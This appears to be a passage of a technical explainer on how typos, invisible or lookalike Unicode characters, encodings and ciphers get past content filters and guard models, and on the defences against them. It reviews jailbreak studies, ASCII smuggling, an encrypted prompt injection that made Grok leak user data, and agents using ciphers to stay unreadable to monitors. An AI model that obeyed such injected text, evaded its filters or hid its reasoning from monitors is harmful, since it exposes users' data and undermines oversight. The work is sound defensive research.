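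Tests of classifiers also suggest that the tokenizer affects robustness. Tao and colleagues found that the performance of their nine models under character noise varied by 14.2%, but by only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups whose members shared a tokenizer. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) found that vulnerability to one kind of alteration varied with the tokenizer family. WordPiece classifiers were the most vulnerable, byte-pair classifiers were less so, and Unigram classifiers were not vulnerable at all.

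However, no tokenizer family is best in every case. Tao and colleagues found the most disruption with SentencePiece, a software package whose default method is Unigram, and the least with byte-pair encoding that starts from bytes. Bursztein and colleagues likewise found a classifier with SentencePiece slightly easier to fool than one with byte-pair encoding.

The guard models Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 8B both have 8 billion parameters and use the Llama 3 tokenizer, yet the older model missed 28% of unsafe requests with mixed typos and the newer one missed 8%. Training must account for most of that difference. Size seems to help in Llama Guard 3 but not in ShieldGemma. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed 23%, compared with 8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, whereas the larger ShieldGemma missed more than the smaller one.

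A guard can also have a lower miss rate because it is stricter, even if it reads damaged words no better. Bassani and Sanchez gave the same Mistral model two different moderation prompts. One prompt cut the miss rate on unaltered requests from 13% to 2%, but typos added about 15 percentage points to the miss rate with either prompt. Mixed typos added 10 to 12 points to the miss rates of the original Llama Guard and its Defensive and Permissive variants, which all come from Llama 2-7B. The Defensive variant missed the fewest harmful requests but also blocked the most safe requests containing symbols.

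Even a perfect tokenizer would solve only part of the problem. When Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the unsafe requests as correctly spelled euphemisms, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%, as many as when they could choose among all six disguises. Guard models rely on telltale words, which a writer can avoid without misspelling anything.

### Classifiers that read characters or bytes

A model that reads one character at a time does not use word tokens, so altered characters cannot break them up. Tao and colleagues trained such a model, CANINE, in the same way as three models with ordinary tokenizers. With 10% of the characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its performance, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When they deleted words instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage is specific to altered characters.

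RETVec, the encoder now used in Gmail, represents each of a word's first 16 characters by the binary digits of its code point. A small network then converts the word into 256 numbers. Its designers trained that network on words from 157 languages, adding typos to most of the words, so that a misspelled word gets numbers close to those of the original.

Bursztein and colleagues tested the character-based encoder with three programs that automatically search for character changes that make a news classifier choose the wrong topic. The programs succeeded 44.8% of the time with this encoder, compared with 67.8% with byte-pair encoding and 71.3% with SentencePiece. Without the typo-trained network, they succeeded 45.6% of the time, so nearly all of the protection came from reading characters. The protection was only partial, because the programs still cut the classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to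 51.7%.

The most practical evidence comes from spam filtering. When Bursztein and colleagues replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in one of Google's spam models, the model caught 38% of the spam it had previously missed, with false positives held at 0.8%. The old version had missed only about 1.3% of spam, so the share caught rose by roughly half a percentage point. Google's announcement describes the gain in Gmail as a 38% improvement in the detection rate, which sounds much larger but probably also refers to previously missed spam. The announcement also reports 19.4% fewer false positives, so the extra robustness here did not come from blocking more legitimate mail.

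Text becomes several times longer when each byte is a token, and *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-level language models still lag behind ordinary ones in training efficiency and performance. They are also not always the most robust. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the model with a byte-level tokenizer lost the least accuracy from English spelling and grammar errors (4%), but it lost 22% on average across all changes. The model with the smallest average loss used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 tokens that limits the number of ways it can split the same word.

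The drawbacks of changing the tokenizer matter less for a small classifier than for a chat model. Bursztein and colleagues could not find a good way to generate text with RETVec, but a filter only has to return a label. RETVec also made the spam model 30% faster. Changing the tokenizer is harder when the guard model is itself a large language model, because its pretraining depends on the tokenizer.

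### Training on noisy text

The other remedy is to keep the tokenizer and add altered text to the training examples. In the toy filter, training on enough misspelled spam might raise the weights of the two fragments from 0.1 and 0 to 1.5 and 1.3. The total would then be 0.8 and the probability of spam 0.69, which is enough to block the message again.

Real models improve too, though usually by less. Tao and colleagues replaced half of one model's training pairs with clean and noisy versions of the same sentence. At 10% character noise, the model then kept 59% of its performance, up from 52% but still well below CANINE's 70%. The benefit was larger for a 7-billion-parameter language model that they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Its accuracy rose by 5% at 10% noise and by 19% at 30% noise, with no loss on clean text.

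Training on altered text helps little against some alterations. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B to choose the right ending for altered passages. When the passages had spaces between the letters, the token-based version's score stayed at 46.6 after ten rounds of training, while a byte-level version's score rose from 48.8 to 56.1. Training on altered text and using byte-level input may therefore work better together than separately. Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to train away sensitivity to unusual tokenizations and largely failed, which is another reason not to expect too much from extra examples alone.

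Noise training can also lead a filter to treat misspellings as evidence of spam. If misspellings occur only in the spam examples, the toy filter will raise the weights of fragments in general, and a harmless message with a typo may score 0.69 as well. Granite Guardian's results fit this pattern, though IBM has not published enough about its training data to confirm it. Developers can guard against this by putting the same typos into harmless examples, so that the misspelling itself does not predict the label. They can extend the method to encoded text, but they then have to measure false positives on altered harmless text as well as misses. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this for a content filter.

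## Invisible and lookalike characters, and cleaning text before it is checked

Developers can repair altered text before it reaches the filter, instead of training the filter to handle it. This works best against lookalike and invisible characters, because the Unicode Consortium publishes tables that a program can use to look them up. But nearly all of these characters also have legitimate uses, so careless cleaning damages ordinary text.

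### Why Unicode contains these characters

Unicode distinguishes letters by alphabet as well as by shape. The Cyrillic capital "В" looks like the Latin "B", but its lowercase form is "в", not "b". If the two capitals shared a code point, a program could not tell which lowercase letter to write. Separate code points also make it easier to sort Russian words alphabetically.

Other near-duplicates come from older character sets. Unicode has superscript digits, a single character for the joined letters "fi", and versions of the Latin letters that are as wide as a Chinese character. Because these have their own code points, software can convert an old file to Unicode and back without losing anything.

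Most invisible characters control layout. The table shows the main ones, with uses that the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes.

| Character | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space | Marks where a line may break in Thai, Khmer and other languages written without spaces between words |
| Soft hyphen | Marks where a long word may be hyphenated |
| Word joiner | Prevents a line break |
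| Zero-width non-joiner | Keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join, for example in Persian |
| Zero-width joiner | Joins letters in several Indian scripts, and joins separate emoji into one |
| Tag characters | Identify the region in some flag emoji |

The tag characters include an invisible copy of every letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. The Consortium originally meant them to label the language of a passage, but deprecated this use in version 5.1 as complicated and unnecessary. In version 9.0, it gave them a new use in emoji. The flag of Wales, for example, is a plain flag followed by the invisible letters "gbwls" and an invisible end mark.

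### One message, three different texts

Suppose someone sends the word "umbrella" with a zero-width space after the "b". The recipient sees "umbrella", because the zero-width space is invisible. A keyword filter receives nine code points and finds no match, because "b" and "r" are no longer next to each other. A language model's tokenizer splits the same text into fragments, which the model can usually put back together.

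Tag characters can produce a much larger difference, because they can spell out an entire sentence that the screen does not display. A filter that searches for ordinary letters misses the sentence, but a model may be able to decode it, because tag characters follow the same order in Unicode as the ordinary ones, which is a simple pattern to learn. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, after the old standard for English keyboard characters. They often use it to demonstrate prompt injection, because a person looking at the page or email notices nothing.

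### Invisible characters in phishing email

In February 2026 the senders of a large phishing campaign started using tag characters to mislead filters rather than AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) discovered this while looking for prompt injection with a hunting signature, a rule that searches email for signs of a particular attack. The first version matched every message containing tag characters, including those with the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales. After the researchers excluded those emoji, most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as test messages from people who study AI security.

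The signature matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The whole preceding week had been quiet too, so the jump was not just the campaign resuming after almost stopping for the weekend. Volumes then ranged from 1 to 2.37 million messages per weekday, peaking on 26 February, before falling by about 80% by late March. They dropped sharply again after 15 May. About 96% of the flagged messages came from sender domains made up of financial words such as "capital", "boost" and "loan".

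The researchers read a sample of the messages and found no hidden instructions. The emails offered loans and credit to businesses, and the senders had split words such as "funding" by putting a single invisible tag character inside each one.

Spammers had long done this with other characters. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes campaigns that broke up keywords with invisible characters, and the SANS Internet Storm Center reported a phishing email with soft hyphens in its subject line. The scale and the use of tag characters were new. Some filters may not remove tag characters even if they remove the more familiar zero-width space.

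TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concludes that the evasion failed, because other layers of Microsoft's protection flagged over 99% of the messages without having to detect the tag characters. Those layers include classifiers that read the text, but also checks on the sender's reputation and on links, which do not depend on how "funding" is spelled. The combined figure therefore does not show how well the classifiers did on their own. An organisation that relied mainly on a keyword list could have missed far more of the messages.

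Most of the emails went through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system makes the same decision whether or not a message contains invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. Making the same decision helps only if the system would have blocked the message without those characters.

Microsoft advises operators to remove or normalize tag characters and other invisible characters in an email's subject and body before applying any keyword or pattern rule. It also recommends treating tag characters outside the known flag emoji as a strong warning sign, and cleaning email the same way before passing it to an AI assistant.

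### Cleaning one word step by step

A thorough cleaner has three main steps: it applies compatibility normalization, removes invisible characters, and maps lookalikes. The table shows what each step does to a disguised "umbrella". The disguised word starts with a wide "ｕ", has a zero-width space after the "b", ends in a Cyrillic "а", and is missing an "l".

| Stage | Text | What is still different |
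|---|---|---|
| As received | ｕmb⟨zero-width space⟩relа | Wide "ｕ", invisible character, Cyrillic "а", missing "l" |
| After compatibility normalization | umb⟨zero-width space⟩relа | Invisible character, Cyrillic "а", missing "l" |
| After removing invisible characters | umbrelа | Cyrillic "а", missing "l" |
| After mapping lookalikes | urnbrela | Missing "l" |

**Compatibility normalization.** Text cleaners generally use NFKC, one of four normalization forms defined in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). NFKC replaces characters with simpler equivalents, puts any accents in a fixed order, then recombines letters and accents where Unicode has a single code point for the result. For example, a wide "ｕ" becomes a normal "u", and the joined "ﬁ" becomes two letters.

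NFKC does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, because Unicode treats them as different letters. It also does not remove zero-width spaces. Text made up entirely of unaccented English letters, digits and keyboard symbols passes through unchanged, so NFKC cannot correct an ordinary misspelling or decode Morse code.

**Removing invisible characters.** The cleaner deletes characters that Unicode lists as normally ignorable when displaying text, including zero-width characters, soft hyphens, variation selectors and tag characters. Here this rejoins the two halves of the word but doesn't affect the Cyrillic letter, because it is visible.

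Deleting a character can leave an "e" next to an accent that NFKC would merge with it, so the cleaner should normalize the text again after deleting characters.

**Mapping lookalikes.** The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS 39, 2026) defines a procedure for deciding whether two strings look alike. It converts each string into a "skeleton" by splitting accented letters into their parts, deleting ignorable characters, replacing every remaining character with a standard representative of its shape, and splitting accented letters again. Two strings count as confusable if they have the same skeleton. For text containing Arabic or Hebrew letters, the procedure first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen.

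The skeleton is not always readable English. Unicode's table maps "m" to "rn" because the two letters look like an "m" when side by side, so the skeleton of "umbrella" is "urnbrella". A filter therefore has to convert its keyword list in the same way and compare skeletons with skeletons. Even then, the disguised word doesn't match because it is missing an "l", and the filter needs a spelling corrector or a classifier trained on typos to catch it.

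The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes, which programs use to compare or look up data, and warns that skeletons are not meant for display. Skeletons can also change when Unicode is updated, so a filter that stores the skeletons of its keywords must recalculate them after each update.

The order of NFKC normalization and lookalike mapping also matters. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo counts about 6,565 mappings in the lookalike table, 31 of which conflict with NFKC. For example, NFKC turns the long "ſ" of old printed books into "s", the letter it stands for, but the lookalike table turns it into "f" because of its shape. A filter that mapped lookalikes first would read "ſail", an old spelling of "sail", as "fail".

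### What cleaning damages

All three steps can change the meaning of legitimate text. For example, NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares NFKC to converting text to capitals or lowercase, which helps find matching words but loses information.

Removing invisible characters does the most harm in languages other than English. One Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is incorrect without its non-joiner, and the name of Sri Lanka looks wrong in Sinhala without its zero-width joiner. In Thai, deleting zero-width spaces removes information about where lines may break. Removing invisible characters also strips the region code from the Welsh flag emoji, turning it into a plain black flag.

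A cleaner can avoid much of this damage by looking at the neighbouring characters. The Unicode Consortium gives rules for when identifiers, such as user names and domain names, should be allowed to contain joiners and non-joiners. The rules allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either character in certain consonant clusters in Indian scripts. They don't allow either character between the "b" and "r" of "umbrella".

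These rules would need some adjustment for email or chat text, since emoji also use joiners and ordinary writing is more varied than user names. They also allow some joiners that make no visible difference. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the general rules allow look the same with or without it. The extra checks should take little time because these characters are rare.

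Mapping lookalikes is risky in any text that contains Cyrillic. The Russian word "оса" means "wasp", but its skeleton is the Latin "oca", a South American root vegetable. A model given the skeleton might answer a question about wasps as if it were about the vegetable. English words can also collide. The letter "m" maps to "rn", so "modem" and "modern" have the same skeleton, and a filter searching for one would also match the other.

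Checking whether a word mixes alphabets avoids some of these errors. The check flags "umbrella" written with a Cyrillic "а" but not "оса", which is entirely Cyrillic. However, it misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, such as "scope", an example given by the Unicode Consortium. To catch these, a filter has to use context, such as whether the rest of the sentence is in English.

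### Deleting, flagging, or checking both versions

Deleting invisible characters takes little computation and restores split words, so existing keyword lists and classifiers work again. Replacing lookalikes with the letters they imitate can be just as effective, as it was for the detector of AI-written text that had failed on Cyrillic letters. But deletion also destroys evidence of tampering. An email that offers "funding" may be ordinary marketing, but a tag character inside the word is almost certainly a sign that it's something else.

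Flagging keeps that evidence. Microsoft regards tag characters as a signal with few false positives because they are so rare in ordinary mail. The signature does flag only a tiny share of harmless messages, but that does not mean most flagged messages are malicious. Before 9 February, most hits were harmless even with flag emoji excluded, so blocking every hit in January would have blocked mostly legitimate mail. After that date, nearly all hits belonged to the phishing campaign, although the signature had not changed.

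Flagging would work much worse for all zero-width characters, because a chatbot with many Persian users would receive non-joiners all day. Flags are more useful there if they depend on context. For example, the system could ignore a non-joiner between Persian letters but report one inside an English word.

A third option is to check both the raw and the cleaned text and block a message if either check flags it. The raw text contains the suspicious characters, and the cleaned text contains the words they were hiding. This requires twice as many checks and adds false positives. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, together they will flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same messages.

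Microsoft's email filter can also take a picture of a message and extract the visible text from it. This recovers the words a person would see, however many invisible characters they contain, so it works well against phishing, which targets people. It does not catch hidden instructions to an AI assistant, because they do not appear in the picture.

### Why the filter and the model need the same text

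Cleaning the text that the filter checks, but not the text that the model receives, can make prompt injection easier. Suppose an email contains instructions written in tag characters. The cleaner deletes them, the filter approves what is now a harmless email, and the model receives the original, which still contains the instructions. If the filter had checked the raw text, it might have detected the tag characters.

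The reverse arrangement, in which the filter checks the raw text and a later program cleans it for the model, is also unsafe. Long before chatbots, the Unicode Consortium gave the example of a gateway that blocks the word "delete". The gateway lets "deXlete" through, where X stands for a code point that a later program silently removes, turning the text into "delete" after the check. Replacing X with a visible symbol instead of removing it would keep the word from forming.

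The safest arrangement is therefore to clean the text once, check the result, and pass exactly that result to the model. Any other step that changes the text, such as converting a web page to plain text, should come before the check or trigger a new one. The system can still inspect the raw text for warning signs, as long as the model receives only text the filter has checked.

This limits how aggressive the cleaning can be, because the model has to answer from the cleaned text. A sensible compromise is to change the shared copy only slightly. The cleaner could remove tag characters outside valid flags and zero-width characters where no script or emoji needs them, but leave superscripts and Cyrillic words as they are. The filter could also compute NFKC forms and skeletons for its own checks and discard them afterwards. A false match between "modem" and "modern" might still cause a false alarm,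 but it would not change the user's request.

This compromise leaves some lookalikes in the text the model reads, so the filter's extra checks have to catch them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning needs similar checks, since a model can also learn to use a lookalike symbol during training.

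## Encoded requests and the gap between a model and its filter

Cleaning can undo lookalike and invisible characters, but if the whole text is encoded, the checker has to decode it to find out what it means. One common encoding, designed for sending files as text, turns a message into ordinary letters and digits, so there is nothing to clean. Mapping lookalikes would corrupt the message for any decoder that runs afterwards, because it also replaces some ordinary letters.

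A misspelling also leaves more of the original word intact than a cipher does. If one letter of "umbrella" is Cyrillic, a classifier trained on typos can learn to use the other seven, whereas a letter-substitution cipher can change all eight.

Some encodings are harder to decode than others. A filter can reverse a standard public encoding with an ordinary program, provided it recognises the encoding. But a user can also invent a cipher and explain the rule in the prompt. No ready-made decoder exists for such a cipher, so the filter has to follow the explanation, as the chat model does. A language model cannot undo strong encryption just by reading the text and has to run code to do it.

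### The 2023 explanation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explains why models trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them when the requests are encoded. Pretraining covers a huge variety of text, and large models probably learn common encodings from it. Safety training uses a smaller and less varied set of examples, which probably includes nothing as unnatural as an encoded request. As a result, the models can follow encoded instructions, but their training to refuse harmful requests doesn't carry over to encoded ones. The paper calls this mismatched generalization.

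They tested the idea on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. In plain text, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. In the most successful of several tests with one standard encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. These stronger models were more vulnerable because they understood more of the encoded text. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% in that test, and 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

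Claude v1.3 refused every request that relied on a role-play jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it still answered some encoded requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself, since safety training has to cover each new ability. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode a request cannot detect that it is harmful.

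Their evidence for the cause was indirect, because they could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude.

### What later training changed

Developers have since changed how safety training works as well as what it covers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety principles before it decides whether to answer. A model that decodes the request during this reasoning can base its decision on the plain text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) proposes training models to keep their output safe rather than to classify requests as safe or unsafe. That should also help, because encoding a request doesn't make a dangerous answer any less dangerous.

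Some evidence suggests that safety training now affects how models handle encoded text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) asked models to decode easy ciphers. Claude decoded an average of 71% of the harmless texts exactly but only 46% of the harmful instructions. Since the ciphers were the same, the difference probably comes from safety training. Claude still decoded nearly half of the harmful instructions, though a model that decodes an instruction may not carry it out.

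*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that the mismatch persists in a newer model. Models also answer some requests that they can recognise as harmful. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models to classify requests and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the requests it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A separate filter could have blocked those answers, but better decoding would not have prevented them.

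### Filters that cannot decode

Mariaccia and colleagues also tested filters, including five specialised products. Some of these detected almost no requests in a standard encoding. General chat models, asked only whether a request was harmful, did much better overall. The best, GPT-4, wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless requests.

One of the specialised filters, LLM Guard, also missed harmful requests in plain language, catching none in nine of the eleven categories. Mariaccia and colleagues think such filters look for the typical form of known jailbreaks, and so miss both plain requests and unfamiliar encodings.

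Specialised filters have improved since then. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. On plain requests and replies, the best specialised filters detected 93% to 96% of harmful content, about the same as the best general models. Specialised filters were typically about five times as fast as general models.

General models still did better on jailbreaks, with a higher median detection rate on three of four datasets and a lower median false positive rate. However, the closed frontier models cost 10 to 100 times as much to run. Encodings were only one of the 13 techniques in the main jailbreak dataset, so these results do not measure decoding alone. Within a family of models, the more capable ones did not consistently detect more, although newer or larger ones raised fewer false alarms. A filter has to be able to read an encoded request, but it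 may still classify the request incorrectly.

Price and speed therefore push operators towards filters that are less capable than the model they protect. This matters because the model can still give a useful answer to an encoded request that gets past the filter.

### How much performance a jailbreak costs

The jailbreak tax is the performance a model loses under a jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, measured it for 28 jailbreaks. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used techniques such as role play. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, either for Anthropic's bug bounty or at the British and American government AI institutes.

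The study covered five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was also run a second time at its maximum thinking effort. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. These harmless questions stood in for the dangerous ones a real attacker would ask. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would also look for the most effective one.

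They measured the loss in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku normally scored 64.6% and averaged 39.1% under the jailbreaks. The absolute loss is the difference, 25.5 percentage points. The relative loss is the share of the normal score that disappeared:

1 − (39.1 / 64.6) = 39.5%

Averaged over all jailbreaks and benchmarks, the relative loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. The absolute losses were 20.4 and 7.1 points. The table gives the accuracy of these two models in percent. Its second column shows the average gain in points, without any jailbreak, when the models could reason before answering.

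| Benchmark | Gain from reasoning (points) | Haiku 4.5: normal | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6: normal | Opus 4.6: jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 1.1 | 82.2 | 55.1 | 33.0 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 2.3 |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 53.7 | 37.5 | 30.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| VCT Text | 7.5 | 47.9 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 | 6.3 |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 31.1 | 97.0 | 73.2 | 24.5 |
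| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 92.4 | 87.3 | 5.5 |

The two measures can rank the models differently. On CloningScenarios, which asks about long laboratory procedures, Opus lost more points than Haiku (23.8 compared with 17.9) but a smaller share of its score, because its starting score was much higher. This benchmark accounts for two-thirds of Opus's average loss. On the other four, Opus lost an average of 2.9 points.

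Even under the jailbreaks, Opus at maximum effort outperformed the unaltered Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized Claude model, on all five benchmarks.

### Decoding first, then reasoning

The loss from jailbreaks shrank in stronger models, but more gradually for complex ciphers than for other techniques. Role play and similar techniques caused a large loss in Haiku, but the loss fell sharply in Sonnet 4, the next model up, and mostly stayed low in the models above it. The strongest models handled several standard encodings with almost no loss, while a few elaborate ciphers remained difficult for all of them.

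Zhu and colleagues checked three models' written replies on GPQA Diamond to see whether each had decoded the question correctly. Decoding success correlated strongly with success on the task (*r* = 0.793, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku could not. The explanation for the correlation is fairly obvious, since a model that cannot decode a question can only guess the answer, although the correlation alone does not prove this.

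The models also lost more performance when a jailbreak added more tokens to the prompt (a rank correlation of 0.69), and this was true of ciphers and other jailbreaks separately. How unusual the tokens were had no significant effect.

Performance generally fell more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mainly tests recall. Haiku lost roughly the same share on every benchmark, presumably because it often failed at the decoding stage. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at its ordinary setting, ranking the benchmarks by loss gave nearly the same order as ranking them by how much reasoning helps (a correlation of 0.90).

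Zhu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that decoding uses some of the capacity the model needs for a long argument, so small mistakes accumulate. Five benchmarks are also too few to establish the pattern. The pattern is weaker at maximum thinking effort, where Opus lost a slightly smaller share on GPQA Diamond than on VCT Text, which depends much less on reasoning.

A preliminary experiment with agents, which work through a task in many steps, found larger drops in performance. Under nine jailbreaks, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training fell by an average of 40% on open-ended biology tasks. With a simple letter-substitution cipher, it fell by only 1.7%. In 2023, Claude v1.3 gave unclear replies to 91% of requests in that kind of cipher.

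These figures do not measure what an agent could do while remaining unreadable to a monitor. At first, the agents decoded the instruction once and did the rest of the work in plain text. When Zhu and colleagues pushed them to keep using the cipher, they used it in 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns, depending on the cipher, and a monitor could have read the other turns.

### What the deployed classifier caught

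Zhu and colleagues then tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifier, which runs alongside the company's stronger models and judges a reply together with the prompt. They used 25 harmful biology requests and three protected models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They counted a jailbreak as evading the classifier if the exchange was not blocked.

The classifier caught most of the jailbreaks nearly every time, including many that severely reduced the model's performance, so an encoding can impair the model without getting past the filter. But some complex ciphers evaded the classifier in 52% to 92% of cases, and these reduced the model's capability by about a third.

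These rates are imprecise. With 25 requests, 52% means that 13 got through, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. Some of the unblocked exchanges may also have been harmless. If the model misread the cipher and replied with nonsense, the exchange still counted as evasion. The study measured the loss of capability on harmless benchmark questions, not on these 25 requests, so it does not show how useful the unblocked replies were.

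Even so, the results fit the argument for safety-capability parity. The ciphers that evaded the classifier were complex, but the chat model could still partly decode them. Most simpler encodings no longer worked.

### Why a safety case should not count on the loss

A developer making a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, could argue that jailbreaks are tolerable because they make the model's answers much worse. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this, mainly because this drop in quality shrinks as models improve. The drop measured on one model will probably overstate the protection in its successor.

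A model that loses a large share of its ability can still be very capable. If Opus lost a third of its normal 92.4% score on GPQA Diamond, it would still score about 62%, close to Haiku's score without a jailbreak. Whether that is safe depends on what a model at Haiku's level could help someone do, which the percentage lost does not measure.

An attacker can keep the loss small. The strongest attack in the study evaded the classifier in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%.

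The losses on CloningScenarios and on the agent tasks were substantial, so a developer might still show that a particular jailbreak makes a particular model much worse at a particular task. Zhu and colleagues say that risk assessments should assume no loss of capability unless someone has tested that exact combination. They tested only Claude models but expect other families to follow the same trend.

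### Encrypted instructions in web pages

The jailbreaks in Anthropic's study came from the user, but encoded text can also come from a third party. The security company Adversa AI demonstrated this with strong encryption in August 2026. Its *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a prompt injection against Grok, xAI's chatbot. When a user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing encrypted instructions, Grok decrypted them with its code-running tool, followed them, and sent the user's private data to the attacker. The user did not have to click anything and saw no warning.

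The data included the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026). Adversa AI reported the problem to xAI on 3 June and tried to contact the company twice more in August. It had received no reply when SecurityWeek published *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*. The attack still worked on 19 August, and the next day Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data.

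The attack on Google's Gemini was a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, because the researchers entered the encrypted request themselves. They obtained content that Gemini normally refuses to produce, but their success rate fell sharply between June and August. SecurityWeek reports that they do not know whether Google had updated its filters, changed the model, or both.

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) explains that current guardrails usually scan incoming text without running code or decrypting anything. The encrypted instructions were therefore a meaningless string to the scanner. Using a more capable language model as the scanner would not have helped, because reading alone cannot undo strong encryption. The plain text first appeared after the scan, inside the chatbot's own code tool. Adversa AI found that the models then treated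 it as more trustworthy than the same words in a prompt, because it was the output of code they had just run.

The check came before the step that produced the dangerous text, as with the Unicode Consortium's gateway that blocked the word "delete". An operator could scan the code tool's output before the model reads it.

Adversa AI recommends controls that do not depend on reading the instructions. The system around the model should track where each piece of text came from and hold back any tool call whose inputs derive from a web page or decrypted content. It should also raise an alert when the model fetches a page, decrypts part of it and then contacts an outside server, even if each step looks harmless alone. In Grok's case, blocking that last step would have kept the data private even though the scanner had missed the instructions.

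## Detecting text that looks encoded, and the cost of false alarms

A filter that cannot decode a text can still test whether it looks like ordinary language. The test that takes the least compute uses the tokenizer, which splits ordinary language into fewer tokens than strange text of the same length.

### Characters per token

Shifting every letter of "umbrella" three places down the alphabet gives "xpeuhood". A tokenizer is very unlikely to have a single token for this string, so it splits the string into shorter pieces, perhaps including the word "hood". Encoded text therefore usually needs more tokens than the same text in plain English.

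Characters per token (CPT) is the number of characters in a text divided by the number of tokens. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) calculates it for two paragraphs of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. The passage has 613 characters, which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into 128 tokens, so its CPT is 613 / 128 = 4.8. When every letter is shifted three places in the alphabet, the passage still has 613 characters but takes 294 tokens, and its CPT falls to 613 / 294 = 2.1.

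CPT-Filtering flags any text whose average number of characters per token (CPT) is below a threshold. It does not require knowing how the text was encoded, and it adds almost no computation because the text has to be tokenized for the model anyway.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested it on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways: binary digits, Base64 (the standard encoding for sending files as text), a three-place letter shift, reversed text, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The table shows the best threshold for each tokenizer and how accurately that threshold separated plain prompts from encoded ones, in percent.

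| Tokenizer | CPT threshold | Reversed text | Each of the other four encodings | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 |

For each tokenizer, the filter's accuracy is identical on four of the encodings, most likely because it caught practically all of those encoded prompts and its errors were plain prompts flagged by mistake. Since each comparison had equal numbers of plain and encoded prompts, an accuracy of 99.6% would then mean that the filter flagged 0.8% of the plain ones. The false positive rate would range from 0.4% with Llama's tokenizer to 1.2% with Gemma's.

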